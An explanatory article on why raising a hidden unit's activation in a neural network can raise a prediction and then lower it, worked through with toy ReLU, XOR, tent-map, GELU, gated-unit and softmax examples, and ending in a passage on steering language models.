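# Non-monotonic relations between hidden-unit activations and predictions in neural networks

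## Hidden units, predictions and the idea of evidence

An artificial neural network turns an input, such as an image, into a prediction by passing numbers through layers of simple components. The components between the input and the output are called hidden units, and each produces a single number, its activation. Raising a hidden unit's activation can raise the prediction of a label up to a point and lower it beyond that point, or raise the prediction for one input and lower it for another. Such relations are non-monotonic, and they can arise in ordinary networks. People who study trained networks nevertheless often treat a high activation as evidence for a label. For example, if a unit is strongly active on pictures of wheels, they may assume that its activity supports the label "car", and that more activity supports it more strongly.

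### A classifier small enough to work by hand

A feedforward network is a chain of functions, which artint.info's *Feedforward Neural Networks* writes as f(x) = fₙ(fₙ₋₁(…f₂(f₁(x)))). Each function is a layer. The last is the output layer, and the others are hidden layers.

An ordinary hidden unit multiplies each number from the layer below by a weight, then adds up the results and a constant called the bias. This sum is the unit's pre-activation. The unit then applies a fixed activation function to this sum, and the result is its activation. A very common activation function is ReLU, max(0, x), which leaves positive values unchanged and sets negative ones to zero. Transformers, the networks behind current language models, often use GELU, a smooth function similar to ReLU. *On the Mechanistic Interpretability of Neural Networks for Causality in Bio-statistics* (2025) notes that GELU is non-monotonic.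 As the pre-activation increases from far below zero, the activation first falls slightly and then rises. Anyone making a claim about a unit therefore has to specify whether it concerns the pre-activation or the activation.

Suppose a network with one hidden layer of three ReLU units labels animals "cat" or "dog" from two measurements. For one animal, the measurements are 1 and 2.

| Hidden unit | Pre-activation | Activation | Weight to "cat" | Weight to "dog" |
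|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2×1 + 0.5×2 − 1 = 2 | 2 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| B | −1×1 + 1×2 = 1 | 1 | −1 | 0.5 |
| C | 1×1 − 2×2 = −3 | 0 | 4 | −1 |

The output layer computes a raw score, or logit, for each label. The logit for "cat" is 1.5×2 − 1×1 + 4×0 = 2, and the logit for "dog" is 0.5×2 + 0.5×1 − 1×0 = 1.5. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their total, which gives 62% for "cat" and 38% for "dog".

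### What training constrains

Training starts from random weights and a set of examples with known labels. For each example, a loss function turns the prediction into a penalty. For classifiers, the loss is usually the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct label, so if the animal is a cat, the toy network's loss is −ln 0.62, or about 0.48. The gradient is the list of rates at which the loss changes with each weight and bias. Gradient descent repeatedly moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss.

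Backpropagation computes the gradient efficiently, though people often use the word for the whole training procedure. *Learning representations by back-propagating errors* (Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, 1986) describes it as two passes. The forward pass computes the activations, as above. The backward pass starts from the error at the output and works back one layer at a time, using the chain rule. In the toy network, with "cat" correct, the loss changes with the cat logit at a rate of 0.62 − 1 = −0.38 and with the dog logit at a rate of +0.38. The weight from A to the cat logit multiplies an activation of 2, so the loss changes with that weight at a rate of −0.76, and a step of size 0.1 moves the weight from 1.5 to about 1.58. One layer further back, the rate for A's activation is −0.38×1.5 + 0.38×0.5 = −0.38, so a higher A would have lowered the loss. If "dog" had been correct for the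 same input, the rate would have been +0.62, and a lower A would have lowered the loss.

An example changes A's incoming weights only through those rates, multiplied by the inputs. A itself has no target value. Rumelhart and colleagues defined hidden units this way, as units whose "actual or desired states are not specified by the task". The loss depends on the hidden units only through the outputs, and no term in it measures whether a unit consistently supports one label. Carbonnelle and De Vleeschouwer (2019) go further in *Experimental study of the neuron-level mechanisms emerging from backpropagation*, pointing out that gradient descent treats the network as an unstructured collection of parameters and ignores its division into units. In their own small experiment, however, the units behaved in a fairly orderly way.

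A hidden unit's activation can be reversed without changing the network's predictions. In a unit that uses tanh, an S-shaped activation function that runs from −1 to 1, reversing the sign of the bias and all the incoming weights reverses the activation, because tanh(−z) = −tanh(z). Reversing the outgoing weights as well cancels the change. Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025), in *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, list this sign flip among the weight changes that leave every output the same. A unit that was high for cats is now low for cats, and the loss is unchanged. ReLU units do not allow the flip, but they do allow rescaling, since doubling the incoming weights and bias and halving the outgoing weights also leaves the outputs the same. So an activation of 10 in one unit is not in itself "more" than an activation of 5 in another. These changes show that the direction and size of an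 activation are matters of convention. That is a weaker point than non-monotonicity, because neither change can make a monotonic relation non-monotonic.

In *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026) trained networks of two ReLU units on XOR, the task of telling whether exactly one of two inputs is on. Random starting points led to six different solutions in two families, which computed different functions and had almost unrelated patterns of hidden activity. When networks had more hidden units than the task requires, their patterns could be nearly uncorrelated even if they computed exactly the same function. This is partly because a spare unit whose outgoing weights are zero may respond strongly to some class of inputs and still contribute nothing to any prediction.

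But Theiss and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions, choosing the network with the smallest weights among those that compute the same function determines the pattern of hidden activity. Each feature's weight in that pattern then reflects its contribution to the output. Many training recipes include a penalty on large weights, which pushes towards such networks. Dropout, another common ingredient, pushes towards units with steadier effects. *Improving neural networks by preventing co-adaptation of feature detectors* (Hinton and Srivastava, 2012) proposed leaving out each hidden unit with probability one half on every training example, so that no unit could rely on particular other units being present. A unit then has to be useful on average across a huge variety of internal contexts, but it can still push the prediction the wrong way in some of them.

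### How activation came to be read as evidence

Training does not require hidden units to stand for things, yet people expect to find units that do. Carbonnelle and De Vleeschouwer trace this expectation to the first artificial networks, such as Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron of 1958, whose units had a binary threshold and were either on or off, as if a feature were present or absent. They suspect that this design was modelled on the brain, where some neurons seem to respond in this way. Horace Barlow, a British neuroscientist of vision, stated the idea most sharply in 1972. The fifth of his five "dogmas" about sensory neurons, which Information Philosopher's *Horace Barlow* reprints, holds that a high firing rate means high certainty that the neuron's trigger feature is present. The equivalent view of hidden units, which is the one at issue here, is that high activation means high certainty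 that the unit's feature is present. *A Survey on Neural Network Interpretability* (2020) likewise compares the search for concepts in hidden units to the "grandmother cell" hypothesis, the notion of a neuron devoted to one familiar person or thing.

Early work with backpropagation seemed to support the idea. Rumelhart and colleagues trained a network on two family trees, one English and one Italian, and found that one hidden unit mostly distinguished the nationalities, another encoded a person's generation, and a third encoded the branch of the family. But the trees have three generations. If a single unit separates all three, one of them must have an intermediate activation, so higher activation cannot simply mean that this generation is more likely.

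Once image networks worked well, researchers looked for units that detect particular features by collecting the inputs that activate each unit most. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) challenged this practice, reporting that single units looked no more meaningful than random directions, which are random weighted combinations of all the units in a layer. On handwritten digits, the images that most activated a single unit shared a visible trait, such as a rounded lower stroke, but so did the images that scored highest on a random direction.

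Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, reached the opposite conclusion by counting the concepts that single units detect. They studied a convolutional network, which scans an image for the same patterns at every position. For each unit, they set a threshold that only the top 0.5% of its activations exceeded, and compared the image regions above it with regions that people had labelled as concepts such as lamps, wheels or grass. A unit counted as a detector for a concept if the overlap was more than 4% of the combined area. They then rotated a layer of 256 units at random, which mixes the units without losing information, and the number of distinct concepts with a detector fell by 80%. This count seems better evidence on whether single units are special, at least in that network, because Szegedy and colleagues only looked at rows of pictures.

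A match between a hidden unit and a concept in images is not evidence that higher activation steadily increases support for a label. The test's threshold discards 99.5% of each unit's activations, and the test compares the unit with the image, not with the prediction. In *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, Freiesleben (2023) argues that a unit represents a concept only if it is active when the concept is present (coactivation) and removing or manipulating it changes the part the concept plays in the prediction (functional role). He finds that supposed concept units often coactivate only weakly with the concept and do not share its functional role.

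### Where the reading is exactly right

There is one place where a unit's effect really is steady. In the last hidden layer, each logit is a weighted sum of activations. For the toy network:

cat logit = 1.5·A − 1·B + 4·C

Increasing A by one raises the cat logit by 1.5, regardless of A's starting value or the values of B and C. *Visual Neural Decomposition to Explain Multivariate Data Sets* (2020) builds a method on this property, using networks with a single hidden layer and one output. In these networks, a prediction is high only if at least one unit with a positive weight is active enough and the units with negative weights are mostly inactive.

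Even here, more activation doesn't always mean more support, because the sign of the outgoing weight determines the direction of the effect. B is a ReLU unit, and raising its activation always lowers the "cat" logit. *How Important Is a Neuron?* (2018) criticizes using activation as a measure of importance, because a ReLU unit's activation is never negative but its influence on the prediction may be. The exact result also applies only to logits. Softmax probabilities depend on all the logits and can behave differently.

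A change in a real input also rarely affects only one hidden unit. If the animal's first measurement changes from 1 to 2, A rises from 2 to 4 and B drops from 1 to 0. The cat logit goes up by 4, of which A's rise accounts for 3 and B's drop for 1. Someone who looked only at A and the output would overestimate A's effect.

### Monotonicity, and three things that look like its failure

A hidden unit's response curve isolates its effect by showing how the prediction changes with that unit's activation while the other units in its layer are held fixed. The curve is monotonic if it never falls or never rises. *MonoNet* (Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez, 2019), which is about networks built to have this property, gives a formal definition for functions of several variables. A function f(x₁, …, xₙ) is monotonically increasing if, for every i, it never falls as xᵢ increases, whatever values the other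 variables are fixed at. It is monotonically decreasing if it never rises under the same conditions. For hidden units, testing one unit at a time is convenient because one unit may raise a logit while another lowers it.

Because the condition must hold for every choice of the fixed values, a unit can fail the test if just one of its response curves changes direction. It can also fail when every curve is a straight line, if some lines go up and others go down. Even when the unit passes, the records of a dataset can show a bend. In the toy formulas below, a is the unit's activation and b is the activation of another unit in the same layer.

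| What happens | Toy logit | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|
| The response curve changes direction | 4a − a² | Salt improves a soup up to a point and then spoils it. |
| The sign depends on context | a·b, where b is 1 or −1 | Opening a window cools a room in winter and warms it in a heatwave. |
| The statistical relation across a dataset is bent | a − b, where b is large whenever a is large | Patients on the highest doses recover least often, because doctors give those doses to the sickest. |

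The formula 4a − a² rises until a reaches 2 and then falls, whatever the value of b. If the inputs in a dataset never drive a beyond 2, the data will show only the rise. The formula a·b has no turning point in a for any fixed b, but raising a increases the output when b is 1 and decreases it when b is −1. Inputs behave similarly in the network that Rumelhart and colleagues trained to detect mirror symmetry in a row of six inputs. Switching on one input completes the symmetry if its mirror partner is on and breaks it if the partner is off, so a single input is no evidence either way. The network's two hidden units have a much simpler effect, since each suppresses the "symmetric" output whenever it comes on.

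The formula a − b has the same form as the last layer of a classifier, where each unit has a constant effect on the logit, so raising a by one while b stays fixed always adds one. Suppose three inputs produce the (a, b) pairs (1, 0), (2, 0) and (3, 4), which give logits of 1, 2 and −1. As a increases across these inputs, the prediction rises and then falls, but only because b rises from 0 to 4 on the third input.

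The log-likelihood ratio, a statistical measure of evidence, fits this dataset-wide relation. It is the logarithm of how many times more probable an activation is when the label holds than when it does not. If activations around 3 occur on 20% of dog pictures and 5% of other pictures, the likelihood ratio is 4 and its natural logarithm is about 1.4, which is moderate evidence for "dog". That figure would be the same if the unit's outgoing weights were all zero, because it describes only how activations and labels occur together, which is Freiesleben's coactivation in numerical form. A response curve describes what the rest of the network does with the activation, and drawing one requires changing the unit's activation and rerunning the later layers.

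## How later layers can reverse a unit's effect

A unit in the last hidden layer acts on each logit through a single weight, so its effect on that logit never changes sign. A unit in an earlier layer acts on the logit only through the units above it, and its effect depends on which of them are active. As its activation increases, the logit can therefore rise and then fall, or fall and then rise, even when every other unit involved has a monotonic effect.

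### Adding up the paths

Let h be the activation of a unit with one hidden layer between it and the logit z. In that layer, h has weight wⱼ in the pre-activation pⱼ of unit j, and the unit's activation φ(pⱼ) has weight vⱼ in the logit. If h rises by a tiny amount, pⱼ changes by wⱼ times that amount. The activation of unit j changes by φ′(pⱼ) times the change in pⱼ, where φ′(pⱼ) is the slope of the activation function at pⱼ, and the logit changes by vⱼ times the change in that activation. Adding up over all units in the layer gives the slope of h's response curve:

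dz/dh = Σⱼ wⱼ · φ′(pⱼ) · vⱼ

Each term corresponds to one path from h to z. With more layers in between, a path runs through one unit in each layer and contributes the product of the weights along it and the slopes of the units it passes through. The slope of the response curve is still the sum of the contributions from all paths.

A ReLU has slope 1 when its pre-activation is positive and 0 when it is negative, so a path through a ReLU network counts either in full or not at all. Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017) prove in *The Shattered Gradients Problem* that the gradient in such a network is the sum of the weights of all active paths. Listing the paths is impractical, because three layers of 100 units contain a million. Chu, Hu and colleagues (2018), in *Exact and Consistent Interpretation for Piecewise Linear Neural Networks*, compute the same sum with one matrix product per layer,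 for any piecewise linear activation function.

After training, the weights are fixed and only the slopes vary with the input. If the activation function never falls, its slopes are zero or positive, so the sign of a path is the sign of the product of its weights. A different input can strengthen the path, weaken it or switch it off, but cannot change its sign. So if every path from h to z is positive, the response curve never falls, whatever the other units do. Non-negative weights guarantee that the curve never falls, as Mikulincer and Reichman (2024) point out in *Size and depth of monotone neural networks*, and so does an even number of negative weights on every path. A reversal needs at least one positive and one negative path.

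Unless the weights are constrained, a unit's paths to the output are likely to have mixed signs. If each path were independently as likely to be positive as negative, ten paths through a single later layer would have only a 1 in 512 chance of all sharing the same sign.

### A rise and a fall from two units

Two ReLU units are enough to produce a reversal:

u₁ = ReLU(h)
u₂ = ReLU(h − 1)
z = u₁ − 2u₂

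| h | u₁ | u₂ | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | −1 |

The path through u₁ has weight 1×1 = 1, and the path through u₂ has weight 1×(−2) = −2. While h is between 0 and 1, only u₁ is active and the slope is 1. Above 1, both are active and the slope is 1 − 2 = −1. For example, h might count the faces in a picture and z might be the logit for "portrait". One face would raise the logit, a second would return it to its value with no faces, and a third would lower it below that value.

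Both u₁ and u₂ rise with h or stay level, and in the last layer raising u₁ always adds to z while raising u₂ always subtracts from it. The reversal comes from combining them, and it occurs at h = 1 because the bias of u₂ is −1. A different bias would move it. The reversal also depends on the size of the negative weight. With −1 in place of −2, z would rise until h = 1 and then stay level, and with −0.5 it would keep rising after that point at half the rate. So paths of opposite sign make a reversal possible, but it happens only where the active negative paths outweigh the positive ones.

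### The same two units compute exclusive-or

Now suppose that two hidden units, h₁ and h₂, feed u₁ and u₂ with equal weights, so that h₁ + h₂ replaces h.

| h₁ | h₂ | h₁ + h₂ | u₁ | u₂ | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The logit is 1 when exactly one of the two units is on, which is exclusive-or (XOR). The weights and biases come from the XOR example in the textbook *Deep Learning* by Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville, which the study notes titled *deep feedforward networks* follow. The textbook's example computes XOR on the network's inputs, whereas this one uses two hidden units followed by two layers of weights.

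Raising h₁ from 0 to 1 adds 1 to z when h₂ is 0 and subtracts 1 when h₂ is 1. The effect of h₁ has a context-dependent sign because h₂ sets the starting point on the same hump as before. Raising h₁ moves z up from the foot of the hump when h₂ is 0, and down from the top when h₂ is 1. When h₂ is 0.5, z starts halfway up, rises to the top and falls back to its starting value, so comparing only h₁ = 0 with h₁ = 1 would show no effect.

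If h₂ is on for half of the inputs, independently of h₁, the average effect of switching h₁ on is ½×(+1) + ½×(−1) = 0, and the average logit is 0.5 whether h₁ is on or off. The log-likelihood ratio is also zero, because h₁ is on in half of the cases where the label holds and half where it does not. Yet switching h₁ changes the answer on every input. If h₂ is on for only 20% of inputs, the average effect is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, and h₁ looks like fairly reliable support for the label. If h₂ is on for 80%, the average effect is −0.6. The network is the same in all three cases, so the average effect depends partly on the dataset used to measure it.

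### Why training arrives at such weights

The labels are not linearly separable, so no weighted sum of h₁ and h₂ can reproduce them. Suppose the sum is a·h₁ + b·h₂ + c and the label holds when it exceeds zero. The two cases with one unit on require a + c > 0 and b + c > 0, which add up to a + b + 2c > 0. The other two cases require c < 0 and a + b + c < 0, which add up to a + b + 2c < 0, a contradiction. *Deep feedforward networks* reports that fitting a linear model to XOR by least squares gives an output of ½ for every input and weights of zero, matching the zero average effects described above.

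A network that gets all four cases right must therefore reverse h₁'s effect somewhere above h₁ and h₂. Whatever its weights, its score must rise when h₁ turns on alone and fall when h₁ turns on while h₂ is already on. Training finds suitable weights by reducing the error. Suppose u₁ and u₂ are already in place and only their outgoing weights, v₁ and v₂, remain to be learned, using squared error and targets of 0 and 1. If training starts from v₁ = 1 and v₂ = 0, the network is right on three cases but outputs 2 when both units are on, where the target is 0. Since u₂ is active only in that case, v₂ keeps falling until the error there is gone. The same error also lowers v₁ at first, but the cases with a single unit on then raise it again. The only weights that remove all the error are v₁ = 1 and v₂ = −2.

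Training all the weights together is harder but usually works. According to the page *XOR*, the network with two hidden units in Rumelhart and colleagues' 1986 work took about 558 passes through the four cases, and only about two runs out of hundreds got stuck.

According to the university notes *The XOR Problem*, only XOR and its negation, out of the 16 possible functions of two on-off signals, are not linearly separable. With more signals, a label can be inseparable without any reversal. For example, no weighted sum can express the rule "A and B, or C and D", but switching a signal on never makes the label false. An inseparable label therefore requires later layers to be nonlinear, but it requires a reversal only when the label depends on a unit in opposite ways in different contexts.

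Training also shapes the layers below, which may remove the need for a later reversal. In the example, u₁ and u₂ have steady effects because the network has already made the necessary combination. If a network classifies its examples perfectly, its last hidden layer must represent them in a linearly separable form. Reversals occur in the layers before that point, where the labels are not yet linearly separable.

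### Folding, and how depth multiplies it

The inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) lie at opposite corners of a square, and u₁ and u₂ send both of them to the same point, where u₁ = 1 and u₂ = 0. The lecture slides *feedforward network* show how a straight line can then separate the labels. The logit z similarly folds the h axis at 1, so the values 0 and 2 give the same z, as do 0.5 and 1.5. A later layer that receives only z cannot distinguish the two values in either pair.

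Folding a strip that is already folded doubles the number of creases. Telgarsky (2015), in *Representation Benefits of Deep Feedforward Networks*, builds on this with what others call the tent map:

m(x) = ReLU(2·ReLU(x) − 4·ReLU(x − ½))

This is the two-unit example again. Setting h = 2x turns the part inside the outer brackets into u₁ − 2u₂, and the outer ReLU sets negative values to zero. For x between 0 and 1, the output is also between 0 and 1, so one copy's output can be the next copy's input, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes.

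| x | 0 | ⅛ | ¼ | ⅜ | ½ | ⅝ | ¾ | ⅞ | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One copy | 0 | ¼ | ½ | ¾ | 1 | ¾ | ½ | ¼ | 0 |
| Two copies | 0 | ½ | 1 | ½ | 0 | ½ | 1 | ½ | 0 |
| Three copies | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

With each additional copy, the output runs through the whole earlier pattern twice as x goes from 0 to 1, once forwards and once backwards, so k copies give 2ᵏ⁻¹ peaks. Ten copies use 30 ReLU units and produce 512 peaks, with 1,023 changes of direction. A network with one hidden layer would need at least 1,023 units to produce as many, because each ReLU adds at most one bend. If x were the activation of a hidden unit, raising it by 0.001 could reverse the unit's effect on the output.

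Telgarsky proves that a shallower network cannot closely approximate such a function without many more units. In one example, 2²³ points (about 8.4 million) lie on a line, with labels that alternate from each point to the next. A network of 46 layers with two units each labels all of them correctly, while any network of two layers with up to 512 units each gets at least a sixth of them wrong. A later, more general form of the result also covers certain convolutional networks and boosted decision trees, according to *Approximation Theory for Neural Networks* (2026).

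Repeated folding needs steep slopes. Ten stacked copies of the tent map have slopes of ±1,024. *Deep Neural Variation Spaces* (2026) considers a tent scaled down to a peak of at most ½. The output of one copy then stays within the rising half of the next, so stacking copies only shrinks the hump. With a peak of 1/6, two copies give a single peak of height 1/18. The paper finds that the advantage of depth for these functions disappears if one measures a network by the size of its weights instead of its number of units. A penalty on large weights should therefore discourage repeated folding, though a single fold adds little to the penalty.

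### Real networks make far fewer turns

The tent map shows what hand-chosen weights can do. To study ordinary networks, researchers count linear regions, the sets of inputs on which a ReLU network computes one linear function. The slopes in the path sum are constant within a region, so a curve can change direction only at a boundary between regions. It doesn't reverse at every boundary, because the slope may change in size but keep its sign.

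Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks*, prove that in a randomly initialised network, the average number of regions along a line through the input space grows in proportion to the number of units, not exponentially with depth. They then trained networks on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten-digit images, and counted the regions along lines through the origin and a training image. The count started at about one region per unit, fell slightly early in training, then rose again, staying close to its initial value throughout. They also found that adding random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to the weights and biases of the tent construction destroyed most of its teeth.

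Those digits may have been too easy to require more regions, so Hanin and Rolnick tested a harder task in a second paper, *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns* (2019). They replaced some of the MNIST labels with random ones, which the network could only memorise. The network had three layers of 32 units. Along a line, each layer can cut every existing piece into at most 33, which allows up to 33³ = 35,937 regions. The theory predicted about 96, one per unit, and they found roughly that many, with slightly more when the network had more to memorise. Their explanation is that a unit creates many boundaries only if its pre-activation crosses zero many times. This requires either very large gradients or very well coordinated ones, and both seem hard to learn by gradient descent.

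These results make a thousand reversals in one response curve very unlikely, but they do not make one reversal unlikely, because 96 regions allow up to 95 turns and the XOR example needs only one. They also concern lines through the input space, whereas a response curve follows one unit in a hidden layer. The layers above that unit form a network with its own regions, which Black, Sharkey and colleagues (2022) call polytopes in *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens*. They took a flat slice through the activation space of a late layer in InceptionV1, an image classifier, passing through the activations for a banana, a coffee cup and a projector. The later layers divided this slice into many polytopes, and a slice at a lower layer would have had far more. Moving in a given direction has a constant effect within a polytope but may have a different effect in the next, although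 Black and colleagues expect neighbouring polytopes to behave similarly.

Patel and Montúfar (2024), in *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks*, describe experiments by Humayun and colleagues in which the number of linear regions near the training data dropped sharply late in training, as the networks became more robust to small adversarial changes to the input. They replicated similar experiments and proved that the density of boundaries between regions near the data limits how much the output can vary there. Late in training, later layers may therefore have fewer places to reverse a unit's effect near typical inputs than farther away.

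Other measurements suggest that some folding is common. In *On Space Folds of ReLU Neural Networks*, Lewandowski, Eghbalzadeh and colleagues (2025) recorded which hidden units were on at each step along a straight line from one MNIST image to another. A unit in the first layer can switch only once along such a line. If a later unit switches on and then off again, its pre-activation has risen and then fallen. Their measure compares the total number of switches along the line with the largest number of units that differ from their starting state at any one step. It is above zero exactly when at least one unit switches back.

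| Network | Hidden units | Share of paths with folding |
|---|---|---|
| Two layers of 30 | 60 | 0.35 |
| Three layers of 20 | 60 | 0.44 |
| Two layers of 300 | 600 | 0.97 |
| Three layers of 200 | 600 | 0.99 |

The jump for larger networks is partly because one unit switching back is enough to count as folding, and they have ten times as many units. The amount of folding per path hardly changed. Networks that failed to learn the task folded less than those that learned it well, which fits the idea that folding helps separate inputs with different labels. *The Space Between* (2025) extends the measure to activation functions other than ReLU and proposes a training penalty on low folding. But these figures describe the on-off patterns of hidden units, and a unit can switch back without reversing any logit.

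Balduzzi and colleagues studied untrained networks with random weights and asked how similar a unit's gradient is for two inputs that may be far apart. They assumed that half of the units in each layer are active for each input and a quarter are active for both, which holds on average in networks that use batch normalisation, a method of rescaling pre-activations. Half of the units that are active for the first input are then also active for the second, so the fraction of active paths that the two inputs share halves with every layer. For a unit L layers below the output, the correlation between its gradients on the two inputs is 1/2ᴸ. At ten layers the correlation is 1/1,024, so the sign of the unit's effect on one input is almost useless for predicting its sign on another.

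They call this the shattered gradients problem, because gradients that vary like noise make a deep network hard to train. This is consistent with the modest region counts. Their example network has 24 layers of 200 units, or 4,800 units in total, and one boundary per unit is enough for the gradient to differ between neighbouring points on their grid of 256 inputs.

Skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output, greatly reduce the problem because they create short paths that do not depend on the units in between. In a network of 100 layers with skip connections, batch normalisation and layer outputs scaled down to a tenth, the theory gives a correlation of 0.7 between the gradients for two inputs. If the gradients are roughly normally distributed, their signs then agree for about three pairs of inputs in four. Transformers also have skip connections, but the calculation does not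 cover them. The theory applies only at the start of training, and Balduzzi and colleagues expect shattering to decrease during training.

### Activation functions that dip below zero

So far, every reversal has needed paths of opposite sign, because the activation functions' slopes were never negative. GELU and SiLU, another smooth activation function common in language models, both have a dip, so their slopes are negative for some inputs. GELU multiplies its input x by the probability that a standard normal variable is below x, and its lowest value is about −0.17, at x = −0.75. SiLU, also known as Swish, multiplies x by 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), and its lowest value is about −0.28, at x = −1.28.

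GELU has a negative slope to the left of its lowest point, so a path with only positive weights can have a negative effect. Suppose a single later unit computes GELU(h − 3) and passes it to the logit with weight 1. The logit is about −0.004 at h = 0, −0.16 at h = 2, 0 at h = 3, and 0.84 at h = 4. It falls and then rises, although there is only one path and no weight is negative. The fall is shallow because the slope of GELU never goes below about −0.13, but a larger outgoing weight would magnify it.

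The dip also means that an activation does not determine the pre-activation behind it. Pre-activations of −0.5 and −1.05 both give a GELU activation of about −0.154. If the pre-activation measures how strongly a pattern is present, every later layer receives the same value from the unit for two different strengths. The dip therefore bends the curve of the prediction against the unit's pre-activation, as well as the response curves of units in earlier layers, but not the unit's own response curve, which is plotted against its activation.

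### Gated units

Many current language models, including Meta's Llama series, use gated units, which multiply two signals. In a common design, the unit computes two weighted sums of its inputs, a gate g and a value v, and its activation is SiLU(g)·v. The value v can be positive or negative.

If h feeds the gate with weight a and the value with weight b, the slope of the unit's activation u with respect to h has two parts:

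du/dh = a·SiLU′(g)·v + b·SiLU(g)

The effect of h through the gate is multiplied by v, which depends on other units and may have either sign. Other units can therefore reverse the sign of a path's effect, whereas in an ordinary ReLU network they can only switch the path off. Suppose h feeds only the gate, with weight a = 1, and raises g from 2 to 3. The activation goes up by about 1.10 if v = 1 and down by about 1.10 if v = −1. A single gated unit can thus reverse the effect of h, which took two ReLUs in the XOR example. Requiring non-negative weights would not prevent this if v could still be negative for some inputs.

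A gated unit can also produce a hump on its own. If g = h and v = 2 − h, the activation is 0 at h = 0, 0.73 at h = 1, 0 again at h = 2 and −2.86 at h = 3. Because the activation is a product, very different states of the layer below can produce the same activation. For example, a gate of 2 with a value of 1 and a gate of −1 with a value of −6.55 both give 1.76.

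## Why softmax and normalisation can turn a rising score into a falling probability

In the cat and dog network, unit A has a positive weight to both labels, 1.5 to "cat" and 0.5 to "dog". Raising its activation from 2 to 3 raises the "dog" logit from 1.5 to 2, but the probability of "dog" falls from 38% to 18%. The softmax causes this fall, not a later layer. It makes the two probabilities sum to one, and the "cat" logit rises three times as much as the "dog" logit. Normalisation layers can have a similar effect on hidden units. They rescale all the activations in a layer together, so raising one unit's activation can lower the others.

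### When a label gains probability

Let h be the activation of a unit in the last hidden layer. The logit for label k is zₖ = wₖ·h + cₖ, where wₖ is the unit's weight to that label and cₖ collects everything that comes from the bias and the other units. When h rises by a tiny amount, the label's term in the softmax, e to the power of zₖ, grows at the relative rate wₖ. The total of all the labels' terms grows at the average of the weights, with each label counting in proportion to its probability, because that is its share of the total. The relative growth of the probability pₖ is the difference between the two rates:

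dpₖ/dh = pₖ · (wₖ − Σₗ pₗ·wₗ)

So a label gains probability only while its weight exceeds the probability-weighted average weight.

Suppose a network labels pictures "puddle", "pond" or "lake", and h grows with the amount of water in the picture. The logits are 0, h and 2h − 4, so the weights are 0, 1 and 2. (If h is a direction and not a single ReLU unit, it can also be negative.)

| h | Puddle | Pond | Lake | Average weight |
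|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.00 | 0.12 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.51 |
| 2 | 0.11 | 0.79 | 0.11 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.49 |
| 6 | 0.00 | 0.12 | 0.88 | 1.88 |

The "pond" logit equals h, so it always rises with h, but the probability of "pond" rises only until h = 2. At that point the average weight reaches 1, which is the weight of "pond". Probability first shifts from "puddle" to "pond", and later from "pond" to "lake", whose logit starts lower but rises twice as fast.

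The average weight never falls as h increases, because raising h moves probability towards labels with larger weights. Its slope is the variance of the weights under the current probabilities. Each label's probability can therefore change direction at most once, from rising to falling. The label with the largest weight always gains probability as h increases, and the label with the smallest always loses it. With only two labels, one has the largest weight and the other the smallest, so neither probability can change direction.

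The position of the peak depends on the other units. If they contributed 0 to the "lake" logit instead of −4, "pond" would peak at h = 0, and raising h from 0 to 2 would lower its probability from 0.33 to 0.12. With −4, as in the table, the same change raises it from 0.50 to 0.79. Whether raising h raises or lowers the probability therefore depends on the context, even though the unit's weights, and so its effect on each logit, stay the same.

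For a unit in an earlier layer, the slope of each logit with respect to h replaces the weight. These slopes can change with h, so the probability can change direction more than once.

### Only differences between weights count

Adding the same constant to all of a unit's weights changes no probability. If the constant is c, every logit goes up by c·h, so every term in the softmax is multiplied by the same factor, which cancels when each term is divided by the total. The weights 0, 1 and 2 give the same predictions as −2, −1 and 0. With the second set, the "pond" logit falls as h rises, but the probability of "pond" still rises and then falls as before.

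A positive weight alone is therefore not evidence for a label. Like the sign of a tanh unit's activation, the sign of a single output weight can be a matter of convention. The difference between two labels' weights is not. The logarithm of the ratio between two probabilities equals the difference between their logits:

ln(p_pond / p_puddle) = h
ln(p_lake / p_pond) = h − 4

Each increase of 1 in h multiplies the odds of "pond" against "puddle" by about 2.72, regardless of the starting value of h or the activations of the other units. It multiplies the odds of "lake" against "pond" by the same factor. A higher h always favours "pond" over "puddle" and "lake" over "pond", but it does not always favour "pond" over all the alternatives together. A claim that a last-layer unit supports a label should therefore specify which alternative the label is being compared with.

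### Steering a language model

A language model gives each token (a word or piece of a word) a probability of coming next in a given context. There are tens of thousands of tokens, and nearly all have a weight between the largest and the smallest. Humps should therefore be common when people steer a model, which means adding a multiple, α, of a chosen direction to its activations to change its output. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) works out how the result depends on α.

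Their proofs concern a simplified model. The vocabulary splits into separate concepts of equal size, such as lower-case letters, capitals and Greek letters, and each context contains tokens from one concept only. The model keeps one freely adjustable vector for each context and multiplies it by a matrix to get the logits, with no layers in between. The proofs rest on two assumptions:

- A token has one probability after contexts from its own concept and a lower, non-zero one after all other contexts.
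- Training has reproduced these probabilities exactly.

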